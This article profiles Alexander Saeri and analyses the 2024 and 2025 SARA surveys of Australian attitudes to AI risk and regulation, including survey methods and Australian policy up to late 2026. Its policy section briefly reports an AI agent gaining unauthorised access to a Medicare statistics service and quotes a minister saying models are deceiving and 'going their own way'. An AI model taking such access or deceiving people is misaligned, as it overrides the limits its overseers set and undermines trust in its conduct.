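# Alexander Saeri and the surveys of Australian attitudes to AI risk

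## Who is Alexander Saeri, and why survey the public about AI?

Alexander Saeri is an Australian behavioural scientist who works on AI governance, meaning the laws, public bodies, company rules and shared norms that shape how people develop, release and use artificial intelligence. He is project director of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group whose AI Risk Repository catalogues risks that other authors have described. He also works at the University of Queensland. He helped lead the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA), in which a national sample of Australian adults said in early 2024 what they feared from AI and what they wanted the government to do about it. A second round followed in 2025.

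The surveys came during a long argument over whether Australia needs AI-specific laws. Ministers and campaigners have both made claims about what Australians want, and a survey is one way to check those claims.

### Career

Saeri trained as a social psychologist at the University of Queensland. His honours thesis (2010) was about how norms, risk and trust affect the way Facebook users protect their privacy. His doctoral thesis (2015) was about collective action by outsiders, meaning people who act on a conflict or inequality between groups they do not belong to. In a 2015 paper, Saeri, Aarti Iyer and Winnifred Louis reported that outsiders' general attitudes to authority and hierarchy predict how they respond to such a conflict. This research was not about AI, but it covered perceived risk, trust and why people take up a public cause, which all matter when surveying opinion about AI.

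From 2018 he worked at BehaviourWorks Australia, a group at Monash University in Melbourne that studies behaviour for government departments and other large organisations. There he spent eighteen months running a survey of COVID-19 behaviour with the Victorian state government. He also worked on "scale up", which means spreading a behaviour-change programme more widely. For BehaviourWorks Australia's *Scale up toolkit*, he and his colleagues drew on an overview of published reviews and eleven interviews with researchers and practitioners.

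In 2019 Saeri founded Ready Research, a volunteer group, with Peter Slattery and Michael Noetel. It does behavioural research on topics of interest to effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Saeri was a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in May and June 2023. CSER's profile *Alexander Saeri* noted his interest in finding out "WHO needs to do WHAT differently" when people communicate about global catastrophes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page now lists all three founders of Ready Research on its core team. The team is based at MIT FutureTech, which studies the technical and economic foundations of progress in computing.

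### AI as a question of behaviour

While at Monash, Saeri presented a poster summarising his approach. Its central claim is that AI is a "socio-technical transition", in which a technology and the society around it change each other. He expected a general-purpose or superintelligent AI to have a greater impact than steam power and electricity. He argued that such transitions are hard for policy makers to handle because they are fast and complex and involve many actors with different incentives. A graph on the poster shows two possible futures for human well-being, depending on whether people make good or poor decisions about how to develop and use AI.

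He took the scheme from earlier work on sustainability. In *Behaviour in transitions*, Kaufman, Saeri and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on how societies change what they produce and consume, and found that only about 4% of the papers focused on behaviour. They identified four perspectives. Researchers taking the "everyday" and "strategic" perspectives criticise a focus on individuals and prefer a broader analysis. The "automatic" and "reflective" perspectives highlight the immediate influences on a person but underplay the context. They saw value in all four and recommended that researchers move between them.

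The poster's four "behavioural lenses" seem to follow the same division, and each has an example from AI. The best known is the question from the Cambridge profile, who needs to do what differently. Saeri's example is citizens who advocate for legislation and for common standards for beneficial uses of AI. The second lens covers biases, habits and "moments that matter". His examples are recommender systems (the software that chooses what people see online) and "expert" AI systems, which can reproduce a society's biases and foster polarisation. The third is about who wins and who loses when interests compete, as in the "race to the bottom" between companies and between states. The fourth covers emerging innovations and social practices, such as norms for how AI organisations govern themselves and what they disclose.

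These are prompts for thinking, and the poster gives no evidence that using them leads to better policy. But they suggest why a behavioural scientist would want to survey the public. The behaviour in Saeri's example is citizens pressing for legislation, and for that to happen, somebody has to find out what legislation they would support. A survey can do this, but it can't show that a person who ticks "agree" will go on to write to a member of parliament.

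Saeri once joked on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, that good AI governance "is pretty easy", and listed what it would take. People would have to settle some questions of moral philosophy that are more than two thousand years old, then work out how to build the answers into software. They would also need international agreement on a system of regulation that does not damage democracy, privacy or free expression, and arrangements sturdy or flexible enough to cope with AI's effects on every part of society. He gave them about five to twenty years to do this, before the technology develops beyond anyone's ability to influence it. He later called the list "cheeky or sarcastic" and said he had written it for colleagues new to AI safety who wondered what a good outcome would look like.

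Saeri's concerns include catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. Researchers set different thresholds for what counts as catastrophic, so an estimate of the risk means little without its threshold. Human extinction is the extreme case. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies and many prominent researchers signed this extinction statement. It brought the risk of extinction from AI into ordinary politics, where few politicians had previously been asked about it.

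### The 2023 consultation

The Australian Government opened a public consultation on "Safe and responsible AI" on 1 June 2023, days after the extinction statement appeared, and closed it on 4 August. Officials had proposed treating a use of AI as high-risk if its impacts were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual". The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) repeats their two examples, surgical robots and self-driving cars, neither of which is much like the danger that the extinction statement describes.

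According to Saeri, people close to the policy did not take that danger seriously. He recalled that Ed Husic, then the minister responsible for industry and science, dismissed concerns about catastrophic risk in a national newspaper opinion piece in June 2023. At a public town hall meeting that August, a senior adviser to Husic's department compared regulating the risks of advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a colony on Mars. Another "key figure" likened AI to a kitchen knife, which can do good or harm. The town hall remarks deserve more caution than the newspaper article, which anyone can look up, because Saeri named neither speaker and was himself a party to the dispute.

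In November 2023 Australia nevertheless signed the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the first global summit on AI safety, along with the European Union and 27 other countries including the United States and China. The signatories agreed to work together on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems then available. Saeri wrote that he was "relieved and happy", because it had never been certain that Australia would sign, and added that action had to follow. Australian campaigners had organised an expert call for the government to take catastrophic risks seriously, and arranged more than 70 submissions to the consultation. Saeri said he would "like to think" that the campaigners had had some influence, but his account doesn't show whether the submissions changed anybody's mind.

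The 70 submissions do bear on what a consultation can show about public opinion. The campaign could account for about one in seven of the just over 500 submissions the Australian Government received. A little more than a fifth of all submissions came from individuals, and 345 people attended the government's virtual town halls. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic said he had heard "loud and clear" that Australians wanted stronger guardrails for higher-risk AI. He had heard from Australians and organisations with the time and motive to respond, whereas a survey is meant to reach people who would never write to a government department.

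### From guardrails to existing law

The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024, at about the time of the first SARA survey. It conceded that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent harms from AI before they occurred. Almost all submitters wanted action, but they differed on its form. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones or a dedicated AI Act.

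The government's immediate steps were voluntary. It would work with industry on an AI safety standard and on options for labelling and watermarking AI-generated material, and set up a temporary expert group. It also promised to consider mandatory guardrails (binding requirements for testing, transparency and accountability) for AI in high-risk settings. Low-risk uses would continue "largely unimpeded". It only recognised a need to consider specific obligations for frontier models. In September 2024 the government published a proposal to make ten voluntary guardrails mandatory.

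The proposal had not become law by Australia's 2025 federal election. Australians for AI Safety, a campaign coordinated by the charity Good Ancestors, scored the parties on two policies: an independent AI safety institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails. Saeri supported the campaign in its press release of 30 April, *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The campaign issued it in response to a survey by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, in which a third of Australians trusted AI systems and more than three-quarters wanted stronger regulation. Saeri said the result fitted what researchers had known since at least 2020, that "Australians want stronger safeguards now".

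He was blunter that August, after OpenAI released GPT-5 and acknowledged that it might help novices create biological or chemical threats. "Identifying catastrophic risks without implementing proportionate controls violates basic risk management principles," Saeri said in EIN Presswire's *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit* (2025). In his view, no safety-critical industry would deploy such a technology with controls that people could easily bypass. He is therefore both an advocate of stronger regulation and a researcher who measures support for it, which is relevant when reading the surveys.

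The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, made the most developed case against a general AI law. *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) recommended AI-specific regulation only as "a last resort", for uses of AI where existing frameworks cannot be adapted sufficiently and technology-neutral rules are unfeasible or inadequate. A technology-neutral rule targets a harm whatever tool causes it. The Commission's example was a 2024 law against sharing sexual images without consent, which applies to both real photographs and AI fakes.

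The Commission therefore wanted each regulator to look first for gaps in the law it already administered. It had three objections to the mandatory guardrails:

- They took no account of what existing or technology-neutral rules could do, and so risked duplicating them.
- They would have classed every general-purpose model above some unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could take in everyday tools such as ChatGPT.
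- They regulated processes such as testing and risk planning, and so did not directly prevent harm.

These reflected an economic worry. The Commission thought AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, though with considerable uncertainty, and it feared that untested rules would discourage firms from investing.

Many who responded to the Commission's inquiry disagreed, including Good Ancestors. Some thought AI was moving too fast to wait for the reviews. The research centre ADM+S argued that existing laws are extremely difficult to apply because AI systems and their supply chains are opaque, and that an overarching statute is needed to make those laws work. The Commission replied that nobody could design such a statute well without knowing where the gaps were. This answer is reasonable for medical devices or consumer contracts, where a regulator already knows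 the field, but weaker for catastrophic risk. The Commission applies its test to each use of AI separately, and a model that could help with both a cyberattack and a pathogen has no single use and no obvious regulator. The Commission did accept that AI might create wholly new harms, and that these might eventually need their own laws.

The Australian Government had by then largely come to the same view. Under its *National AI Plan* (2025), released on 2 December, eight days before the date of the Commission's final report, established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and existing regulators keep responsibility for their own fields. The campaigners got one of their two policies, an AI Safety Institute, which ministers had announced on 25 November. It covers "upstream" risks, which come from models' capabilities and how developers build and train them, and "downstream"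 harms to people when the systems are used. The institute tests and advises but leaves enforcement to others. It is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, whereas the campaign had asked for an independent body.

### The position in late 2026

By July 2026 the institute had begun safety tests of frontier systems and finished a project on the risks of many AI systems interacting, according to *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint statement by six ministers, including Rowland and Wells. The government's tone had also changed. Three years earlier, if Saeri remembered correctly, its advisers had been talking about kitchen knives. Now Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, said that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way", as quoted by Weatherall (2026) in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*.

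In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, responded with a plan for "mandatory" safeguards and a new safety regulator, The Straits Times reported in *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, explained that frontier developers would have to assess risks, report incidents, secure their models during development and after release, and submit them to outside evaluation.

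These duties are narrower than the 2024 guardrails because they would bind only developers of the most advanced models, not everyone who uses AI in a high-risk setting. They are still AI-specific law, which the Commission had wanted to hold in reserve. The Medicare incident resembles one of the gaps the Commission had described, in which the law already covers a harm but the use of AI makes it hard to establish who is liable. The institute continues as the government's testing body. The new regulator could impose significant penalties, but EconoTimes, in *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), reported that the government had set no date for introducing the legislation.

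## What did the 2024 and 2025 surveys ask, and what did Australians answer?

Saeri and his colleagues first asked Australians about safeguards for frontier AI almost three years before the prime minister announced such measures in November 2026. The University of Queensland ran the first SARA survey online with 1,141 adults living in Australia from 18 January to 5 February 2024. It began the day after the government published its interim response.

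### The 2024 design

The Online Research Unit, a company that keeps a panel of people willing to answer surveys, supplied the respondents. The researchers set quotas by gender, age group and state or territory, recruiting until each category had enough people to match the country's population. The sample was not random, because nobody outside the panel could take part.

The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes* cites the technical report under the names Saeri, Michael Noetel and Jess Graham, in that order. All three worked at the University of Queensland. They described the main results to the public in a March 2024 article, *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, with Noetel as first author.

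The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the effective altruism movement, paid for the survey. Noetel now chairs Effective Altruism Australia, according to the University of Queensland's *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*. Many people in the movement consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious dangers. This may influence which questions researchers think are worth asking, but it doesn't affect who ends up in a sample.

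### From 1,141 answers to a national estimate

The quotas did not cover education. If graduates are more likely to join survey panels and have different opinions about AI, the raw percentages will be wrong for the country as a whole. The researchers corrected for this with multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), which estimates opinion in each demographic group and then weights the groups by their census size. They used 2021 census figures for sex, age, state or territory, and education.

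The analyst begins with a regression, a statistical model that predicts a person's answer from these characteristics. Each group has too few respondents to show reliably what the whole group thinks. For example, dividing adults into two sexes, six age bands, eight states and territories, and four levels of education makes 384 groups. A survey of 1,141 people would have about three people in each group on average, and nobody in some of them.

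A multilevel model gets round this by borrowing information from similar people. Roughly, it works like this:

group estimate = w × (average answer in the group) + (1 − w) × (average the model predicts for similar people)

The weight w is close to 0 for groups with very few respondents and approaches 1 for groups with many. Suppose all three respondents in a group agree with a statement, while the model predicts 75% agreement among people like them. If w is 0.13, the estimate for the group is about 78%, not 100%.

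The analyst then turns to the census. This is the poststratification step:

estimated opinion = sum of (group size × group estimate) / total population

An invented example shows how much weighting can change a result. Graduates are 70% of a sample but 30% of the population, and 85% of graduates and 70% of everyone else support a statement. The raw figure for support is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 70% = 80.5%. Weighting by census shares gives 0.3 × 85% + 0.7 × 70% = 74.5%. The six-point difference arises because the sample has too many graduates.

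MRP can correct only for the characteristics in the model. If people who join survey panels are more or less worried about technology than others of the same sex, age, state and education, the error stays in the estimate. The results also have sampling error, which in a random sample of this size would be about three percentage points either way for a result near 50%. That margin is only a rough guide for a panel survey, but it means small differences between SARA results don't deserve much attention.

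### Which risks worried people in 2024

The researchers asked about 14 possible bad outcomes from AI. Respondents were most concerned about AI systems that are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. That description could cover both an unreliable chatbot and a system beyond human control. They were also highly concerned about job losses, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. AI-assisted surveillance came near the bottom, along with bias and discrimination in automated decisions.

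This ranking shows only relative concern, so someone may rank bias below cyber attacks and still worry about it. The authors' summaries don't give a percentage for each outcome.

Noetel and colleagues noted that people and organisations had written to the government's 2023 consultation about biased decisions, misinformation that erodes trust in democracy, and inequality caused by unemployment. Of these, only unemployment was also among the public's main worries. In its interim response, the government had concentrated on privacy, online safety and disinformation. Noetel and colleagues concluded that the media and the government were focusing on different risks from the ones Australians thought most important.

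About four in ten respondents supported the development of AI, three in ten opposed it, and the rest did neither. Four in ten expected AI to do more good than harm, and the same share expected the opposite.

Australians were divided about AI but largely agreed on regulating it. A member of the research team tentatively suggested that this is because people like technology but want to be safe when asked what the government should do. He compared this to Australians' support for both acquiring nuclear submarines and banning nuclear weapons. His explanation is plausible, and it would explain why the same person can feel so differently when asked about AI in general and about AI policy.

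### What they wanted the government to do

Respondents chose their top three priorities for the government from a list. Preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" came first. At least one in four people also chose each of the following:

- requiring audits to make sure that AI models are safe before release
- making AI companies liable for harms
- preventing AI from causing human extinction
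- reducing job losses from AI
- making sure that people know when AI has produced what they are reading or watching.

Since everyone had three choices, an option could come first without a majority, and the authors' summaries don't give the percentage that chose the top option. Catastrophe and extinction were separate options, so a person who mainly feared a disaster could choose both. "Bringing the benefits of AI to everyone" was apparently also an option, and fewer people chose it than chose preventing catastrophe.

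Support for a new public body was much clearer. Noetel and colleagues reported that 86% wanted a government body dedicated to regulating AI, and compared this body to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices in Australia. Two-thirds would support a six-month pause in AI development to let regulators catch up. The researchers paraphrased both questions, so it is not certain, for example, whether respondents saw the comparison with medicines before they answered.

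The published figures differ on how many Australians wanted their country to lead internationally on AI. Noetel and colleagues gave nine in ten in their article, but the team has also given eight in ten. The *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, from the campaigning charity Good Ancestors, gave 94%, alongside the 86% for a regulator. The "nine in ten" is for a leading role in international efforts to regulate AI, while the "eight in ten" is for leading its "development and governance", so these may have been two separate questions. A cautious reading is that at least eight in ten wanted Australia to lead in some way.

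### Extinction

The 80% figure in the headline of the researchers' article comes from a question about the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. They reported it as agreement about "catastrophic risks", a broader term, since not every catastrophe would end in extinction.

People can agree with the statement and still hold different views of how large the risk is. The researchers asked about likelihood separately. Respondents judged AI the third most likely cause of human extinction, after nuclear war and climate change and ahead of a pandemic or an asteroid impact. About one in three thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years.

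If 80% agreed with the statement and about 33% thought extinction at least moderately likely, then at least 47% endorsed the priority without thinking extinction even moderately likely. These views are consistent, just as it is consistent to insure a house against a fire you don't expect.

It is less clear what respondents meant by "moderately likely". Noetel and colleagues mentioned three large surveys in which most AI researchers saw at least a 5% chance that superhuman AI would be "extremely bad". A member of the public who chose "moderately likely" might have meant 5% or 50%, so the public's answers can't be compared directly with the researchers' estimates.

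Apart from the question about a pause, the 2024 questions in the authors' summaries involved little obvious sacrifice. One member of the team said he didn't know whether the answers would have changed if the questions had made clear what people would lose by putting risk first.

### The 2025 round

In the second round, the researchers asked directly about some of those trade-offs. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) gives the technical report's compilation date as 26 November 2025. Ministers had announced the AI Safety Institute the day before. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, summarised the answers of 933 Australians. He did not describe how the team recruited them or adjusted the results, so the methods may differ from those used in 2024.

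Saeri's part in this round is also less clear. *UQ Reveals Australia's AI Safety Gap is 4000 Times Bigger Than Thought*, an article on the recruitment website Academic Jobs, names Saeri and Noetel as the leaders of the SARA series, but it is a secondary source. Noetel alone wrote the university's article, and the interpretation of the 2025 results below is his.

| Subject of the question | Answer |
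|---|---|
| How safe AI should be | 94% expect it to be at least as safe as commercial aviation |
| Trust in technology companies to ensure AI safety | 23% trust them |
| Too little regulation or too much | 74% worry about too little, 26% about too much |
| Whether regulation lags behind the technology | 83% believe it does |
| Managing risks or driving innovation | 72% want the government to put managing risks first |
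| A ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| A 50-year delay | A majority would support it |
| A 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | Half would not accept it |

The table uses Noetel's summary of the questions, not their exact wording. He described the aviation standard as a one in 30 million risk of death per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. He did not make clear whether respondents saw these numbers or only had in mind that flying is very safe.

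The forced-choice question about too little or too much regulation offered opposed options and no middle position, so the 74% and 26% add up to 100%. Some of the 74% may be very worried that the government will do too little, while others may lean only slightly that way. When people had to choose, a large majority leaned towards more regulation.

The delay question is more informative because it includes numbers. Respondents had to decide whether a ten-year delay was worthwhile if it cut the risk of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points, or nine-tenths. Four in five thought it was. Noetel's article gives no threshold for "catastrophic", although his examples of what experts fear include biological weapons and nuclear strikes. As he describes the question, respondents also had to work out for themselves what they might miss during the delay, such as new medical treatments.

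Opinion was much more divided when the benefits were explicit. Half of respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI would solve climate change and extend lives by 20 years. The other half accepted the risk or did not rule it out, although it was twice the 0.5% that would remain after the ten-year delay. Public caution about AI seems to depend a good deal on what people think they would get in return.

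Noetel also reported that privacy was the most common barrier to using AI, at 57%, followed by "I don't trust the companies making AI", at 32%.

### Comparing the two years

None of the 2025 results that Noetel published clearly comes from a question worded the same way as in 2024, so they cannot show whether Australians became more worried. In 2024, two-thirds supported a six-month pause to let regulators catch up. The ten-year delay that 80% supported in 2025 came with a promise of a much lower risk of catastrophe, so people may have been responding to that promise rather than becoming willing to wait longer.

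The 2024 respondents picked three priorities from a list, while the 2025 respondents chose between managing risks and driving innovation. Safety ranked ahead of the benefits of AI in both surveys, so the results broadly agree, but they don't show a trend because the questions differed. The 94% for aviation-level safety is also easy to confuse with the unrelated 94% for international leadership in the Good Ancestors paper.

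### What the authors concluded

In 2024 Noetel and colleagues argued that Australians wanted a "regulation-first" approach, unlike the "targeted and voluntary" one in the government's interim response. This was slightly unfair to the government, which had also promised to consider mandatory guardrails. But its immediate steps were voluntary, and the priorities survey respondents chose included compulsory audits and company liability.

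The authors made seven recommendations. Their results bear most directly on three: a dedicated AI regulator, independent audits of high-risk systems, and corporate liability with redress for people harmed by AI. They also called for a safety laboratory able to audit or monitor the most advanced systems, robust standards for responsible development, more public investment in safety research, and public involvement in decisions about AI. The article reports no survey results on these four. They may be sensible ways to prevent the outcomes respondents feared, but they rest on the authors' own judgement of what would work.

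In an article after the 2025 survey, Noetel disputed the Productivity Commission's view that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort. He argued that distrust was the real obstacle to adoption, and that people would use AI more once it became "genuinely trustworthy". He noted that aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals all have their own rules, and argued that systems that can pursue goals by themselves create risks that consumer law does not cover. The article's title refers to another of his arguments, which compares experts' estimates of AI risk with the safety of flying.

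The survey supports part of Noetel's case. Confidence is hard to build on self-regulation when only 23% of people trust the companies to keep AI safe. But the Commission was worried about whether firms would invest, and a survey about the public's own use of AI can't settle that question. The most common barrier, privacy, also fits the Commission's approach fairly well, since privacy law already exists and applies to more than AI. Noetel's case is stronger for catastrophic risks, which have no obvious regulator.

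Saeri recommended mandatory safety testing for frontier systems, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Nine in ten respondents said such safeguards would increase their trust. Albanese's plan of November 2026 includes incident reporting and outside evaluation.

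## Do the answers show what Australians want?

When the SARA team presented its 2024 results on an online forum, some sympathetic readers had trouble believing them. One thought the public's answers were suspiciously close to the views of specialists in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and worried that the survey had led people to overstate their concern. Another had expected present-day harms such as bias to rank higher relative to catastrophic risks.

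### Did the questions produce the concern?

A member of the team replied that the answers did not surprise him much. Members of the public had also rated the risk from AI as high, at about 5%, in surveys for an earlier forecasting tournament. He doubted that most people, himself included, were good at judging probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. His reply makes the SARA result look less odd but adds to the doubt about what respondents meant by "moderately likely". He admitted that clearer trade-offs might have changed the answers.

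The 2025 questions partly deal with this, but the one about a ten-year delay gave a starting risk of 5%. Even people who thought AI harmless had to answer on that basis, so the 80% who supported the delay did not necessarily believe the risk was that large. The question that set a 1% risk against large benefits came closer to a real trade-off, and only half refused the risk.

An American poll gives some idea of how much wording can matter. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a milder version of a question from the pollster YouGov about pausing some AI research. YouGov had found 58–61% in favour, and one of its versions mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities mentioned only "some" leaders, added that others disagreed, and found 51% in favour and 25% opposed. The milder wording may not explain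 the whole difference, because one YouGov version also included an opposing view and still found 60% support. But if the wording of SARA's question about a six-month pause inflated support by ten points, the true figure would still be a little under 60%.

Rethink Priorities also tried to find out whether people were hiding their real views. It asked respondents what percentage of Americans they thought would call extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, while 9% held that view themselves. People sometimes attribute to others an opinion they are embarrassed to admit, so the direct answers may have understated concern. Respondents may also have been bad at guessing what others think. Either way, the result gives no sign that they exaggerated their own concern.

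The wording also became looser after the survey. "Extinction" became "catastrophic risks" in the article by Noetel and colleagues, and just "AI risk" in the headline. Someone who read only the headline could conclude that 80% of Australians rank AI risks such as biased hiring software alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### Agreement and everyday worry

In the same American poll, researchers asked separately about opinions and worry. They recruited 2,444 adults online and, like the SARA team, used MRP to estimate national opinion. Seventy per cent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. About 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, compared with about a third of Australians nine months later. But 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects.

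AI also came last when respondents chose the most likely cause of extinction from five named threats, with 4% choosing it, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. In SARA, AI came third, ahead of pandemics and asteroids. The countries and dates differ, but the question format also matters, because when people can pick only one threat, AI could be the second choice of half the population and still come last.

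People who agree that preventing extinction should be a global priority are judging what governments ought to do, and they may not worry about it much. Worry depends on how often something comes to mind and how close it feels. Losing a job is easier to picture than extinction, and people may feel they can do something about it. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" is also ambiguous, since people may use it to mean that an outcome is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. In its poll, worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do general harm than with expecting extinction.

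Australian evidence is similar. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,010 adults, which Talbot Mills Research ran from 20 to 28 January 2026 with quotas and weighting. The Minderoo Foundation (2026), a philanthropic organisation, commissioned the survey. Asked in their own words for AI's biggest risk, 22% named job losses and 10% named loss of control or misaligned AI. When shown a list, 68% were concerned about AI becoming conscious and escaping human control. The open question asked for only one risk, so prompting does not explain the whole gap. Still, many people who express this concern would not have raised it first.

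The list also produced a different ranking from SARA's. Misinformation and criminal misuse came top at 84%, followed by privacy at 82% and unreliable or biased outputs at 81%. CFOtech Australia reported that in another survey, by the Canberra think tank the Tech Policy Design Institute, the public's top priorities for government were privacy, jobs and workers' rights, and misinformation. These results undermine SARA's conclusion that the government was focusing on the wrong risks, since privacy and disinformation were two of the government's main subjects in early 2024. SARA's most popular option, "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes", was also so broad that somebody worried about cyber attacks, weapons or a failing power grid could reasonably have chosen it.

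Few Australians know what the government is already doing. Only 9% in the Safe AI Campaign survey had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan, about two months after ministers announced them. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG study that campaigners cited before the 2025 election, found that 90% of Australians were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. So most of the 74% of SARA's respondents who worry more about too little regulation than too much are expressing a general preference for caution, because they can't be judging rules they have never heard of.

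This matters politically because governments can more easily ignore weakly held opinions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) described surveys of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The researchers also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. The researchers wanted to mobilise the public, so they were testing what moves people to act. A person may well agree with the extinction statement but ignore a campaign about extinction.

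### How much a story changes concern

If people have not thought much about AI risk, a small change in what they read might alter their answers. The article *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* summarises an experiment on this that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. The researchers recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read one short story about an AI risk: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Half the stories followed a single victim and half described the scale of the problem with statistics. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

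Concern rose after every kind of story, but slightly more after the stories about one victim. The difference was 0.06 points, which would be 1.5% of the range of a five-point scale. Participants found the single-victim stories more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Whether they thought people could control the risk made almost no difference. The researchers did not vary vividness on its own, so the evidence that vividness caused the extra concern is weaker than the evidence that the single-victim stories did.

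Describing a victim instead of giving statistics therefore does not greatly change attitudes to AI risk. The rise after every story is still a reason for some caution, because a survey taken just after a widely reported AI accident might find more concern than one taken a month earlier. Everyone read a story, however, so there was no comparison group to show whether part of the rise may have come from answering the same questions twice.

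Greater concern also doesn't necessarily mean more support for a law. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) noted in *The elusive power of the individual victim* that a single victim generally encourages donations more than a group does, but that studies of policy support have found the opposite. The experiment also provides little evidence about extinction, which has no individual victim to describe yet. The most compelling story, which came closest, was a fictional account of a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed.

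### When the middle option is missing

Many people who answered SARA's forced-choice questions in 2025 might have preferred a middle option. The Safe AI Campaign survey allows a comparison, because the same people answered both with and without one.

When first asked, 36% of respondents chose "strict rules that limit risk, even if it slows innovation", 53% chose a balanced approach with "clear rules to protect people, but still allow innovation", and only about 5% chose minimal rules. A similar share were unsure. The pollsters then asked those who had chosen the balanced approach which way they leaned, "even if only slightly". With these leanings added, 69% chose or leaned towards strict rules and 22% minimal ones.

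Nearly half of that 69% had therefore first chosen balance. Among the people who chose balance, about three in five leaned towards strict rules and one in three towards minimal ones. SARA's 72% for managing risks is very close to the 69%, and probably includes a similar number of people who would have accepted a compromise. It does not show that 72% want strict rules however much they limit innovation.

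But the middle option included "clear rules", so choosing it was not a vote against regulation. Together, the middle and strict options attracted 89%. That is close to SARA's 86% support for a dedicated regulator, although a person can want clear rules without wanting a new body to enforce them. Gillespie and colleagues found that 77% of Australians thought regulation necessary and only 30% thought existing laws and safeguards adequate. But 80% also expected oversight by the government and existing regulators, which is compatible with the Productivity Commission's approach.

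The lack of a neutral answer also affects how pessimistic Australians seem. Roy Morgan, a polling company, surveyed 3,543 adults by text message from 2 to 4 October 2025 and gave them no neutral option. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 65% took the view in the title and 35% thought AI solved more problems than it created. The company reversed the statement for half the sample, which guards against some people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. In the Safe AI Campaign survey, which allowed "unsure", 46% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, 33% thought the reverse, and 21% were unsure. Optimists made up about a third in both polls, and Gillespie and colleagues found 30%. Most undecided Australians therefore seem to choose the pessimistic answer when they have to pick one.

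Roy Morgan also asked whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". One in four said yes. Even a tiny chance is a risk, so it is hard to reconcile three-quarters saying no with SARA's finding that a third of respondents thought extinction at least moderately likely. SARA's question covered 50 years, which may explain some of the gap. The yes-or-no format may also have led people to say no if they thought extinction was improbable.

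Unlike SARA's two rounds, these polls can show change over time. The share who told Roy Morgan that AI creates more problems than it solves rose by eight points between 2023 and 2025, and the share who saw a risk of extinction rose from 20% to 25%. In the Talbot Mills surveys, support for strict rules rose from 28% in August 2025 to 36% in January 2026, while the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits stayed at 46%.

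More recent polling has covered narrower subjects. Talbot Mills Research's *Consolidated findings* (2026) includes a May 2026 survey of 1,011 adults about data centres, the buildings that house the computers that run AI. Of those surveyed, 40% viewed data centres favourably, 33% viewed them unfavourably and 27% were unsure. Only 55% said they knew what data centres were. Forcing respondents to choose a side would have hidden that uncertainty. In focus groups in May and June, participants wanted government to regulate AI, mainly because they thought the industry had too great a conflict of interest to regulate itself, though some doubted that government could keep up.

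All these polls could share a bias if people who answer surveys worry more or less about AI than other people do. The little evidence available suggests they worry less. Rethink Priorities found that Americans who seldom use the internet tended to be more concerned about AI. *AI Adoption in Australia*, a partnership between the Australian National University and Google, found greater concern among older and less educated Australians. Online panels that miss such people would tend to understate concern.

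### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

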